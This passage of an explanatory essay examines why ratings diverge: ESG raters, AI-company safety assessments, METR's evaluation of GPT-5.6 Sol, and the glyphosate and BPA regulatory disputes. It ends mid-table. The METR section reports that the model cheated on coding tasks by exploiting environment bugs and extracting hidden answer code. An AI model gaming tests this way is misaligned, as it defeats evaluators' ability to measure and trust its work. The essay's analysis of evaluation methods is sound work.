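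Correlations between pairs of ESG raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies. Berg and colleagues note that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, whereas each ESG rater has to decide what good performance is. A company in the top tenth of Sustainalytics' ratings could be below average in another rater's.

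The raters' scoring sheets overlapped much less neatly than those of A and B. They contained 709 indicators in total, between 38 and 282 each, under incompatible headings. Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators by the attribute each one describes, regardless of the rater's data or method. They created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same attribute, which produced 64 categories. The water category has eleven indicators, including Refinitiv's for water recycling and Sustainalytics' for water management programmes. An indicator with no counterpart at another rater got its own category.

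They then averaged each rater's indicators within each category, which gave each company a score from each rater in each category. They also rescaled each rater's scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one across the companies, so the results don't reflect whether one rater is consistently harsher than another.

Next they estimated the weights, because they did not know exactly how each rater combined its indicators. For each rater, they used a regression to find the non-negative weights that best reproduced the overall ratings from the category scores. The estimated formulas accounted for between 79% (MSCI) and 99% (KLD) of the variation in a rater's ratings. MSCI's figure was the lowest because it uses different weights for different industries. Within a single industry, the formula accounted for well over 90%.

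The last step was to split the gap between each pair of raters. For raters A and B, with category scores c and weights w, the gap B − A is the sum of three parts:

scope part = Σ w_B c_B (categories only B covers) − Σ w_A c_A (categories only A covers)

measurement part = Σ w\* (c_B − c_A) (shared categories)

weight part = Σ [(w_B − w\*) c_B − (w_A − w\*) c_A] (shared categories)

The weights w\* are a compromise fitted to both raters' ratings. Using them to compare the category scores avoids having to choose between A's weights and B's, so the order of replacement doesn't matter. But the formula depends on the rescaling. A rescaled score of zero means that the company is average, so an extra category in which it is average leaves its rating unchanged. On the plant's scale from 0 to 10, the same formula would assign 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points to scope, although adding emergency response raised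 B's total by only 0.5, from 6.5 to 7.0. The other 1.3 points replace what the total lost when the other items' weights were reduced.

Berg and colleagues summarised the results over all 924 companies by dividing the variance of the gaps into shares for scope, measurement and weighting. Each part's share is its covariance with the whole gap, divided by the variance of the gap. The shares add up to 100%, and a share can be negative if that part tends to offset the others.

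On average over the fifteen pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The pairs varied widely around this average, as these examples show:

| Pair of raters | Measurement | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 17% | 81% | 3% |
| KLD and Sustainalytics | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 79% | 19% | 2% |
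| S&P Global and MSCI | 52% | 59% | −10% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 56% | 38% | 6% |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Measurement was the largest part of KLD's divergence from Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global and Refinitiv, but scope was the largest part of its divergence from MSCI. MSCI bought KLD in 2010, and Berg and colleagues think that the two ratings probably drew on very similar data. That would make their scores less likely to differ in the categories they both covered.

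The label "scope" can also be misleading, and the 81% is an example. MSCI has "exposure scores" for how relevant an issue is to a company, in addition to scores for how well the company manages it. The exposure scores work much like weights that vary from company to company. Because no other rater has an equivalent, the calculation treats them as extra items and assigns their effect to scope. Reconciling KLD with MSCI would therefore require discussing how much each issue should matter for each company, as well as which issues to include.

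### Why weights made so little difference

The small share for weight is surprising because the raters had very different priorities. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Yet weight accounted for only 10% of the divergence between them.

Weighting adds little to the gap, probably because many companies get similar scores from a rater across several categories. If a company scores 6 in every category, any weights that add up to 1 give a total of 6. Weights matter more for a company that scores 2 in some categories and 9 in others. Berg and colleagues found that a tenth of S&P Global's categories explained 75% of the variation in its overall ratings, so the other categories added fairly little new information.

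Weights are also the easiest part of a framework to change, because two raters could adopt the same ones without collecting new data. But Berg and colleagues point out that this would achieve little. At the plant, too, agreeing on relative weights would close only about half a point of the three-point gap. Weights could matter much more elsewhere, for example if two assessors both gave a tank a 1 for the quantity stored and a 9 for the people nearby.

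### The line between scope and measurement

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues explain that if they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common and all the divergence would have counted as scope. When they used 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board instead of their own 64, measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%.

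At the plant, too, whether a difference counts as measurement or scope can depend on how the items are divided. Suppose A based the score for people nearby on the village's residents, and B based it on workers at a factory next door. If there is one item called "people nearby", the difference between A's 5 and B's 7 counts as measurement. If there are separate items for residents and workers, A has scored only the first and B only the second, so the difference counts as scope, even though the plant, the assessors and their totals are the same.

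Berg and colleagues also split the divergence using regressions, and found that scope was as important as measurement and weight was still minor. When they repeated the original calculation with 2017 data and without KLD, measurement was again the largest part. Together, these results are strong evidence that scope and measurement both contributed a lot to the divergence of ESG ratings and that weight contributed little. The exact figures of 56% and 38% depend more on the method. They are also averages for one kind of rating, so there is no reason to assume that 56% of a gap between two engineers comes from measurement.

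### What the measurement part contains

Differences in measurement, like differences in scope and weight, can come from method alone, because two raters can score the same category differently without disagreeing about any fact. Berg and colleagues give the example of labour practices, which one rater might measure by staff turnover and another by the number of labour-related court cases against the company. A company with low staff turnover and many court cases would do well with the first rater and badly with the second, even if both raters accepted both numbers.

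This is a framework difference within a single category. To find out whether there is also a substantive conflict, someone would have to compare the raters' answers to the same narrow question, such as how many employees left last year. That comparison is rarely possible with ESG data because most raters do not share the raw data behind their indicators.

A few categories cover narrow facts that are on the public record, such as whether a company has joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles for businesses, or whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board. Berg and colleagues say both facts should be unambiguous, yet the raters' scores had a correlation of 0.92 for Global Compact membership and only 0.59 for the separation of chief executive and chair. A rater may have made a mistake, used an older record or defined the category differently. These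 are not deep disagreements about the company, and checking the record would resolve most of them.

Some correlations were negative. Companies that scored well on lobbying with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's ESG. The raters may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. A negative correlation would also arise if one rewarded companies for disclosing their lobbying and the other penalised them for the amount of lobbying disclosed.

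Noise probably also contributes to the measurement part. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the environmental dimension as a whole, which combines many such categories. Berg and colleagues note that this could happen if each category score contained random errors that partly cancel out in the total. It could also happen if a rater were strict about a company's water use and lenient about its energy use. The raters did not score the same company twice in the study, so we can't tell how much of the divergence is noise.

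The 2.0 points at the plant could have the same mixture of causes. A might have scored the quantity stored on an ordinary day and B the quantity when the tank is full. B might have a recent count of the people nearby that A has not seen. Or they might have the same documents and definitions but disagree about how much chemical the tank holds. The calculation would return 2.0 points for measurement in every case.

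### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found a pattern in part of the measurement divergence that they call the *rater effect*, known in psychology as the halo effect. A company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in other categories, even when other raters disagreed.

The rater effect explains about 15% or 16% of the variation in scores for the categories that all the raters share. When these scores are pooled, the company being scored explains 22% of the variation, and adding which rater scored which company raises the figure to 38%. When the comparison also allows each company to be better in some categories than in others, adding the rater raises the figure from 47% to 62%.

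A rater effect, unlike severity, concerns one rater's view of one company. It resembles a stable pattern in the noise equation, but it affects many items at once.

One possible cause is how raters organise their work. When one analyst scores a company in every category, a good general impression of the company can influence all its scores. Having each analyst score one category for every company limits this effect, because an analyst's impression of a company can then influence only one of its scores. An authority could divide the scoring of its plants the same way, with one engineer scoring the quantity stored at every plant and another scoring the population nearby.

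The regressions do not prove that a general impression is the cause. A rater who discovered that a company had falsified its reports would have good reason to lower the company's scores in many categories. Other raters, unaware of this, would keep their scores high, which would look like a rater effect. Someone would need to ask the rater for the evidence behind each score to tell the two explanations apart.

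B scored the plant two points higher than A on each of the two shared items, the quantity stored and the people nearby. If B saw a rusty gate on arrival and formed a low opinion of the whole plant, and that opinion raised both scores, an official should not treat them as two separate reasons for concern.

### Two ratings of one AI company

Several organisations now rate how well AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence that the non-profit collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, which covers 37 indicators in six domains. They gave letter grades for whole domains, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received the highest overall grade, a C+.

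SaferAI, a research non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies. The assessment covered only the document in which each company sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Companies call this document a safety framework, but this report calls it a safety policy to avoid confusion with an assessor's framework. SaferAI scored each policy on 65 criteria with fixed weights, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic again came first, with 34% overall. It scored 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance.

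The overall C+ and the 34% differ greatly in scope. The institute's index includes the models' safety test results, the watermarking of AI outputs and military uses of AI, none of which the SaferAI assessment covers. Safety policies are one of the index's six domains, and the institute averages the domain scores to get the overall grade, so this domain accounts for a sixth of it.

A fairer comparison uses only the domain called Safety Frameworks, in which Anthropic received a B−. The four indicators there follow SaferAI's own structure, and SaferAI gave the institute its underlying evidence, but the institute's reviewers did all the grading. Even with most of the difference in scope gone, the two assessments still differ in several ways:

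| | Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks domain | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Result for Anthropic | B− | 34% |
| Items | 4 indicators | 65 criteria under the same four headings |
| Weights | Each reviewer's own | Fixed and published |
| Scale | Letter grades, F to A+ | 0% to 100% |
| Scoring | Average of the reviewers' grades | Researchers' initial scores, which two others reviewed |
| Evidence | Collected up to 3 June 2026 | Policy version 2.2, May 2025 |

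The evidence may explain more of the gap than anything else, because the two raters judged different versions of the policy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. Some of the difference between the B− and the 34% may therefore reflect changes at Anthropic rather than disagreement between the raters. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 34% should not be read as SaferAI's verdict on the newer policy.

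The Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) allows a closer match, because Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was still in force when the index gave the company a C+ for Safety Frameworks in December 2025. The grade rose to a B− after the policy changed, even though the institute's 2026 report criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause development. The report also praises the policy's detail and its commitments to third-party audits, which may have outweighed that criticism. The institute had also added a reviewer to the panel, so the policy may not be the only reason the grade changed.

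It is not clear how far apart a C+ and 34% are, because the two scales have different reference points. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe them as an aspirational benchmark. A company that combined the best feature of every policy they assessed would have scored only 51%, so 34% is a good result among AI companies. The institute's reviewers also used absolute standards, but there is no evidence that their C+ corresponds to any particular percentage on SaferAI's scale. The institute counts a C+ as 2.3 on a scale whose top grade is 4.3. Converting that to 53% would make its reviewers look 19 points more lenient than SaferAI, but the different reference points make that comparison unreliable.

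Differences in ranking are easier to interpret than differences in level because they do not require converting between scales. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute's overall grades have put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to scope, since they scored only explicit commitments in the policies, whereas other raters also consider evidence such as a company's safety research. They see the assessments as complementary rather than conflicting.

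Scope is a reasonable explanation for the overall grades, but it explains less of the difference within the Safety Frameworks domain, which also covers the companies' published policies under the same four headings. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain in December 2025. Other causes must contribute, and measurement may be one of them. SaferAI gives lower scores to wording that leaves a company free to decide later, and Stelling and colleagues found more of it in Google DeepMind's policy than in Meta's. The institute's reviewers may have been less concerned about such wording.

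Weights are another candidate, because a modest change in them is enough to reverse SaferAI's ranking. Its scores for the four dimensions were:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | 40% on treatment, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 21.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 21.6% |

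A reviewer who accepted all of SaferAI's scores but gave more weight to how companies treat risks would rank Google DeepMind first. The one-point difference is also small compared with the steps on SaferAI's scale, where a criterion that a policy "partially" addresses gets 25% and one that it "moderately" addresses gets 50%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about where the line falls. For both reasons, neither ranking of these two companies is very informative on its own.

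SaferAI scored Anthropic between 21% and 49% on the four dimensions, so no weighting of those dimensions could take Anthropic's total outside that range. A reviewer who thought the policy deserved 60% on the same scale would have to disagree with some of SaferAI's item scores or with how it weighted criteria within a dimension.

No one outside the institute can calculate a full split for Anthropic like the one for the plant, because the institute does not publish a grade for each indicator and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Berg and colleagues could estimate the weights behind ESG ratings because they had category scores for hundreds of companies. The index has only nine companies, and each reviewer may have used different weights.

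Fixed weights make it much easier to check how a different score would change the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an older scoring sheet on the institute's website, lists criteria with percentage scores and fixed weights. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks described in the literature and 10% for justifying its omissions. Each score counts for half of a subtotal, which is therefore 30%. A reader who would give Anthropic 50% on both can work out that the subtotal would rise to 50%.

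Discretion also lets an expert give due weight to a serious flaw that the scoring sheet barely mentions, whereas a fixed formula may let good scores elsewhere hide it. But readers who disagree with the grade can't tell whether they disagree with the expert about the company's policy or about what matters in it.

### One evaluator, three results

A single assessor can get very different scores from the same tests, depending on one rule. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

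GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon under three rules:

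| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Counting runs with cheating as failures or successes is a measurement choice, because the runs stay in the data and only their scores change. Leaving them out changes the scope. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, which helps explain why the confidence interval for that estimate is so wide. Each interval covers the uncertainty under one rule but leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use.

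If three evaluators had each used a different rule for scoring cheating, they could have reported 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours while agreeing about everything the model did. Someone who saw only the numbers might have assumed that the evaluators disagreed widely about the model's abilities. The evaluators could also have had a real conflict, for example about whether the model cheated in a particular run. METR notes that the result depends on how it detects cheating as well as on how it scores cheating.

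The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to give the model long programming jobs needs finished work that follows its instructions, so it has good reason to count cheating as failure. For someone trying to find the limit of the model's abilities, this rule may give too low a figure, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can give too high a figure, because finding the answer in a hidden file does not show that the model could have worked it out.

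The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer reported that, under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's figure of over 270 hours with the other models' standard results would have made it look far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

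## When is a difference of method also a disagreement about the facts?

Evaluators who use different rules for scoring cheating can agree about everything a model did. Other rules include assumptions about the facts of the case. Suppose A's guidelines require assessors to assume that the wall around a storage tank will contain a spill, while B's require them to assume that it won't. Both could attribute the gap in their scores to their guidelines, but those guidelines make conflicting assumptions about whether the wall at this plant will hold, and the authority needs to know which is more likely to be right.

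Regulators have had two long disputes of this kind about chemicals, one over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer and the other over how much bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, people can safely swallow.

### Hazard and risk

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup and the most widely used pesticide ever, so the apparent contradiction mattered to many people.

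The agencies were asking different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, and a risk is an estimate of the harm to expect from exposure to it. IARC classifies hazards by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how many cancers they cause. Bayer, which now owns the Roundup brand, quotes IARC's explanation that it identifies cancer hazards even when the risks are very low at current exposure levels, because new uses or unforeseen exposures could raise those risks.

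Suppose a weedkiller adds 1 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime chance of cancer for every milligram absorbed per kilogram of body weight per day. A worker who sprays it and absorbs that dose has an extra chance of 1 in 10,000, while someone who absorbs a thousandth as much from food has an extra chance of 1 in 10 million. One agency could call this weedkiller a cause of cancer while another told people who eat sprayed crops that their risk was very small, and both would be correct.

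EPA's conclusion was closer to the second kind of statement. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, points out that it applied only to "doses relevant for human health risk assessment", which meant the doses people get from residues in food and drink after legal spraying. He found several other differences between the two frameworks:

| | IARC | EPA |
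|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer? | Is it likely to cause cancer at relevant doses? |
| Substance | Pure glyphosate, products as sold, and glyphosate's main breakdown product | Mainly pure glyphosate |
| Exposure | Food, work and unusually high exposures | Typical exposure through food |
| Evidence | Mostly published, peer-reviewed studies | Mostly unpublished studies that manufacturers commissioned |

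Glyphosate is sold and sprayed in *formulated products*, which also contain ingredients such as surfactants. Surfactants help glyphosate get into the plant, but they can also help it get into human cells, and some are more toxic than glyphosate. In one test on human blood cells, a Roundup product damaged DNA at one-fiftieth of the concentration at which pure glyphosate did.

The exposures the two agencies considered differ just as much. EPA's 2016 evaluation did not consider cases such as farm workers whose leaking backpack sprayers soak their necks, backs or legs in weedkiller for hours. Benbrook believes IARC would probably not have called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" if it had considered only the substance and exposures that EPA did. This is his judgement, not IARC's, but if he is right, the two agencies may hardly disagree about the risk to people who encounter glyphosate only in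 their food.

### The evidence behind the two verdicts

Benbrook looked most closely at *genotoxicity*, the ability to damage DNA, because he found the largest difference there. He listed the laboratory tests (assays) in each agency's main tables and counted an assay as positive if at least one dose produced a statistically significant response.

| Assays considered by | Number | Positive |
|---|---|---|
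| EPA only | 109 | 7 (6%) |
| Both | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| IARC only | 67 | 55 (82%) |

The overlap was even smaller than the table suggests, because 24 of the 51 shared assays tested formulated products, and EPA gave those little weight. EPA therefore took full account of only 27 of IARC's 118 assays. Two careful panels with the same beliefs about how DNA damage leads to cancer could have reached opposite conclusions from these two sets of evidence.

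Benbrook attributes much of the gap to EPA's focus on pure glyphosate, but his own numbers suggest that the source of an assay mattered far more than the substance tested:

| Positive results | Manufacturers' assays | Published assays |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Formulated products | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |

Among published assays, the share of positive results is only eight percentage points higher for formulated products than for pure glyphosate. The gap between published and manufacturers' assays is much larger, with the published share 65 points higher for pure glyphosate and 75 points higher for formulated products. These shares don't reflect the dose each assay needed, so formulated products may still be much more toxic. But an agency that relied on published assays of pure glyphosate alone would also have seen mostly positive results.

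Part of the difference comes from the choice of test. More than half of the manufacturers' assays looked for mutations in bacteria, and none of those was positive. EPA requires only one such test for an ingredient like glyphosate, and Benbrook suspects that the others did little more than add negative results. Manufacturers ran only two assays that detect DNA damage directly, both negative, while journals published 68, 59 of them positive.

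The choice of test can't fully explain the difference, because results also differ within a single type of test. Both groups often tested live mammals for *micronuclei*, small fragments of DNA that indicate damaged chromosomes. Micronuclei appeared in 1 of 29 assays by manufacturers and 10 of 20 in published studies.

There are several possible reasons. Researchers who run studies for regulators sometimes record a positive response but classify the assay as negative, for example because they consider the dose excessive or because the chemical was killing the cells in some other way. Researchers outside industry may leave negative results unpublished. If glyphosate had no effect and each assay made five independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, 23% of assays would still be positive by chance. The 89 positive published results would then require about 390 assays, including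 about 270 negative ones that were never published. That seems a lot for one chemical, so chance and selective publication probably don't explain all the positive results, though badly run experiments might.

### Criticism from both sides

Mother Jones (2016) reported that EPA scientists dismissed some of the studies behind IARC's verdict as "low quality". EPA (2019) also criticised IARC for leaving evidence out, calling its own analysis more robust because IARC had considered only eight studies of cancer in animals. EPA considered 15, according to its decision document as quoted by Bayer. IARC admits only data that a journal has published or accepted. This rule lets outsiders check the evidence but excludes well-conducted studies that manufacturers have kept confidential.

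Another argument for EPA's view is that regulators in Canada, Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Japan reached similar conclusions. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the regulators were. According to Benbrook, the other regulators cited mostly the same manufacturers' studies as EPA, so an error in those studies could have misled all of them.

Since 2016, Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing over cancers they attribute to glyphosate. He declares this in the paper and says the lawyers had no role in it. A grant from the Ceres Trust supported the work. The experiment with forensic psychologists showed that experts can unintentionally favour the side that hires them. Benbrook's counts are easier to trust than his interpretation, because anyone can check them against the agencies' tables. But counting gives careless and careful assays the same weight, so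 it can't show which agency judged the evidence better.

Published work isn't always independent either. Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026) reports that a 25-year-old study finding glyphosate safe was retracted in December 2025, after researchers discovered that Monsanto, the original maker of Roundup, had ghostwritten it.

### What remains once the questions match

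Some of the disagreement remains when the questions are the same. The first example is IARC's judgement that there was "sufficient evidence" that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. EPA found that the evidence "clearly" did not support the description "likely to be carcinogenic to humans", its nearest equivalent to IARC's "probably carcinogenic", as quoted in AgriBusiness Global's *EPA Determines Glyphosate Unlikely to Cause Cancer*. Formulated products probably explain little of this difference, since manufacturers gave the animals pure glyphosate in all their long-term studies. Dose may explain more, because a tumour that appears only at a very high dose is evidence of a hazard but may be irrelevant to people who eat traces of glyphosate in bread.

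The second example is whether people who regularly spray formulated products are more likely to get non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. EPA and IARC could both accept this question as stated. Balter, in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*, describes a very large study of agricultural workers that found no correlation between glyphosate use and the disease. Another group re-analysed that study's data together with several other studies and found "a compelling link". Both groups were studying the same substance, kind of exposure and disease, and they had much of the same data. Re-analyses can differ because of choices of method, such as whether to compare non-users with all users or only with the heaviest users. But those choices matter only because the researchers want to know whether heavy use causes lymphoma, and their answers to that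 question conflict.

The dispute continued after new reviews in 2026. In November the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released three documents that re-examine existing studies of people and animals. According to Geekweek's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*, they found positive associations between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, but the results were not fully consistent and should be interpreted with caution. Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, reported experts' view that the findings undermine EPA's conclusion. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, replied that the documents contain no new data and that the existing data do not support much of a link. Both sides had the same three documents, so their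 disagreement isn't explained by one side having evidence the other lacked.

Political pressure also complicates the matter. The institute belongs to the US health department, whose head has argued for years that glyphosate is dangerous. President Trump, however, has declared glyphosate production important for national security.

Court decisions on glyphosate have changed the legal position without settling whether it causes cancer. In 2022, Geekweek reports, a court overturned the human health part of EPA's assessment and ordered a new analysis. EPA withdrew its interim decision but maintains that this does not automatically make its cancer finding incorrect. EPA is right about that, because a court can reject the reasoning behind a correct conclusion. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that users can't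 sue Bayer under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label. That ruling is not evidence that the product is safe, because it concerned who decides what goes on the label.

EPA's next glyphosate assessment could show how much the original difference in scope mattered. It will cover formulated products and exposure at work as well as food, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reports that it is expected in early 2027. If EPA still concludes with this broader scope that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, the remaining gap with IARC will look much more like a disagreement about the evidence. A changed conclusion would be harder to interpret, because EPA will also be considering studies published since its last assessment.

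### Bisphenol A and a thousandfold gap

Bisphenol A (BPA) can pass from packaging into food. Regulators limit it by setting a *tolerable daily intake*, the amount per kilogram of body weight that people could consume every day for life without harm. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut this amount by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) set it at 200 nanograms. A 70-kilogram person could therefore consume 14 nanograms a day according to EFSA and 14,000 according to BfR.

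Strictly speaking, both limits could be correct. EFSA's limit is a dose at which it is confident no harm will occur, and EFSA accepts that people who exceed it won't necessarily be harmed. If 200 nanograms are harmless, so are 0.2. But the agencies disagree about doses between the two limits. BfR thinks 200 nanograms are unlikely to harm the human immune system, if BPA harms it at all, whereas EFSA doesn't think the evidence justifies that confidence.

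EFSA's limit comes from a study of mice. Researchers gave BPA to mothers during pregnancy and nursing, and found an increased share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in the spleens of their young. Th17 cells help to fight fungal infections and are also involved in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis.

Toxicologists call a measurable change that may be a step towards a disease an *intermediate endpoint*. The disease itself, such as asthma or infertility, is an *apical endpoint*. EFSA treated the increase in Th17 cells, an intermediate endpoint, as a harmful effect and calculated its limit from the dose at which the increase occurred.

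### The same mice, two conclusions

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines and their packaging, objected. It and EFSA published a joint report on the dispute (EMA, 2023), as EU law requires when the two can't resolve such a difference. EMA disputed what the increase in these cells in mice meant for people, but not the increase itself.

EMA wanted direct evidence that the change in Th17 cells leads to disease. It pointed out that no animal or human study had shown this, and that a large American research programme had found no immune damage in rats at low doses. EFSA answered that the programme had not examined Th17 cells in mice. It agreed that there was no direct causal link between Th17 cells and one class of allergies, but argued that many studies together linked the cells to other inflammatory diseases.

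The agencies had a similar argument about fertility. In another study, female mice that received BPA had fewer ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs develop. EMA considered an isolated finding in mice too little to establish impaired fertility in women, and noted that the study reported only ratios, not individual follicle counts. EFSA considered the finding consistent with premature ageing of the reproductive system, and added that the standard studies EMA prefers would not have tested for it. An assessor who accepts non-standard studies can catch harms that standard ones don't measure, but will sometimes be misled by a poor study.

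The joint report concludes that the agencies can't agree on a tolerable intake because they have different purposes, tools, methods and definitions of harm. EMA judges specific medicines, in which BPA is usually a trace impurity from the packaging, and companies must submit standardised studies for each medicine. EFSA has to protect the whole population over a lifetime of eating, and it reviewed all the studies it could find, including academic ones that did not follow the official test guidelines.

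But immediately after this explanation, the report lists two main points of divergence. The agencies disagree on what counts as sufficient evidence that the changes in animals are causally associated with harm in people. They also disagree on how to quantify the risk and find the exposure at which BPA is safe.

On the first point, the agencies applied almost the same requirement to the same mice and disagreed about whether the evidence met it, so their dispute is hard to dismiss as a difference of definitions. EFSA's definition of harm does not require an actual disease, but the discussion showed that both agencies accept intermediate endpoints in principle and require a causal link between such an endpoint and a disease.

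EMA's weakest argument was that Europeans have far more BPA in their urine than they would if they consumed only 0.2 nanograms, which it took as a further reason to doubt that such tiny amounts matter. But a limit isn't too low just because most people exceed it. Their exposure would support EMA's view only if there were also good reason to think that BPA wasn't harming them.

### An objector with the same purpose

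The dispute does not seem to come from the different purposes of food and medicine regulation. BfR assesses food and set a limit for the same quantity as EFSA, tolerable daily intake over a lifetime, but it believes that EMA's criticisms of EFSA are essentially the same as its own.

Some of BfR's objections concern facts that researchers could check. The mice in the key study lived in cages made of polycarbonate, which is made from BPA, so they probably absorbed some from the cages. Nobody had tested their feed for BPA either. If the mice took in much more BPA than the researchers gave them, the increase in Th17 cells may have required a higher dose than the study reports. Measuring BPA in mice kept under the same conditions would show whether the extra exposure was large enough to matter.

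BfR also disputes how EFSA converted doses from mice to humans. The two species absorb, break down and excrete BPA at different rates, so assessors have to convert a dose for mice into an equivalent dose for people. EFSA took its conversion factor from a study that followed BPA in the blood of one or two mice for an hour after dosing. BfR preferred two studies with more animals and 24 hours of measurements, which gave clearly different results. BfR estimates that EFSA's choice of study alone made its limit 10 to 100 times too low.

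If that estimate is right, the remaining gap is between 10-fold and 100-fold, because the full gap is 1,000-fold and the separate factors multiply. It would come from BfR's choice of a different endpoint and its different treatment of uncertainty. These are one party's figures, but they show that a large part of the gap depends on how quickly mice get rid of BPA, which is the same whether the assessor works on food or on medicines.

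The agencies also drew different lessons from drugs that counteract Th17 cells or the signals they use. If blocking the cells relieves a disease, the cells probably help to cause it. BfR noted that such drugs had failed against various diseases linked to the cells, while EFSA noted that they had worked against chronic inflammation of the body's linings and that their effect on internal organs was less clear. Both statements can be true, because a drug can work against one disease and fail against another. The agencies would have to discuss the same disease to find out whether they disagree.

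### How much evidence is enough?

Disputes about whether evidence "suffices" are hard to classify because two assessors can give different answers even when they think a harm is equally likely. Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* explains why. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

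Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Suppose p is the probability that a chemical is harmful, M is the cost of missing a real harm, and F is the cost of a false alarm. Treating the chemical as harmless has an expected cost of p × M, while treating it as harmful has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Treating it as harmful is therefore the cheaper choice when

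p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

At the plant, suppose assessors include the villagers' injuries in the severity score only if they accept that the wall might crack. Their decision depends on both the probability and the threshold:

| Estimated probability that the wall cracks | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 50% |
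|---|---|---|
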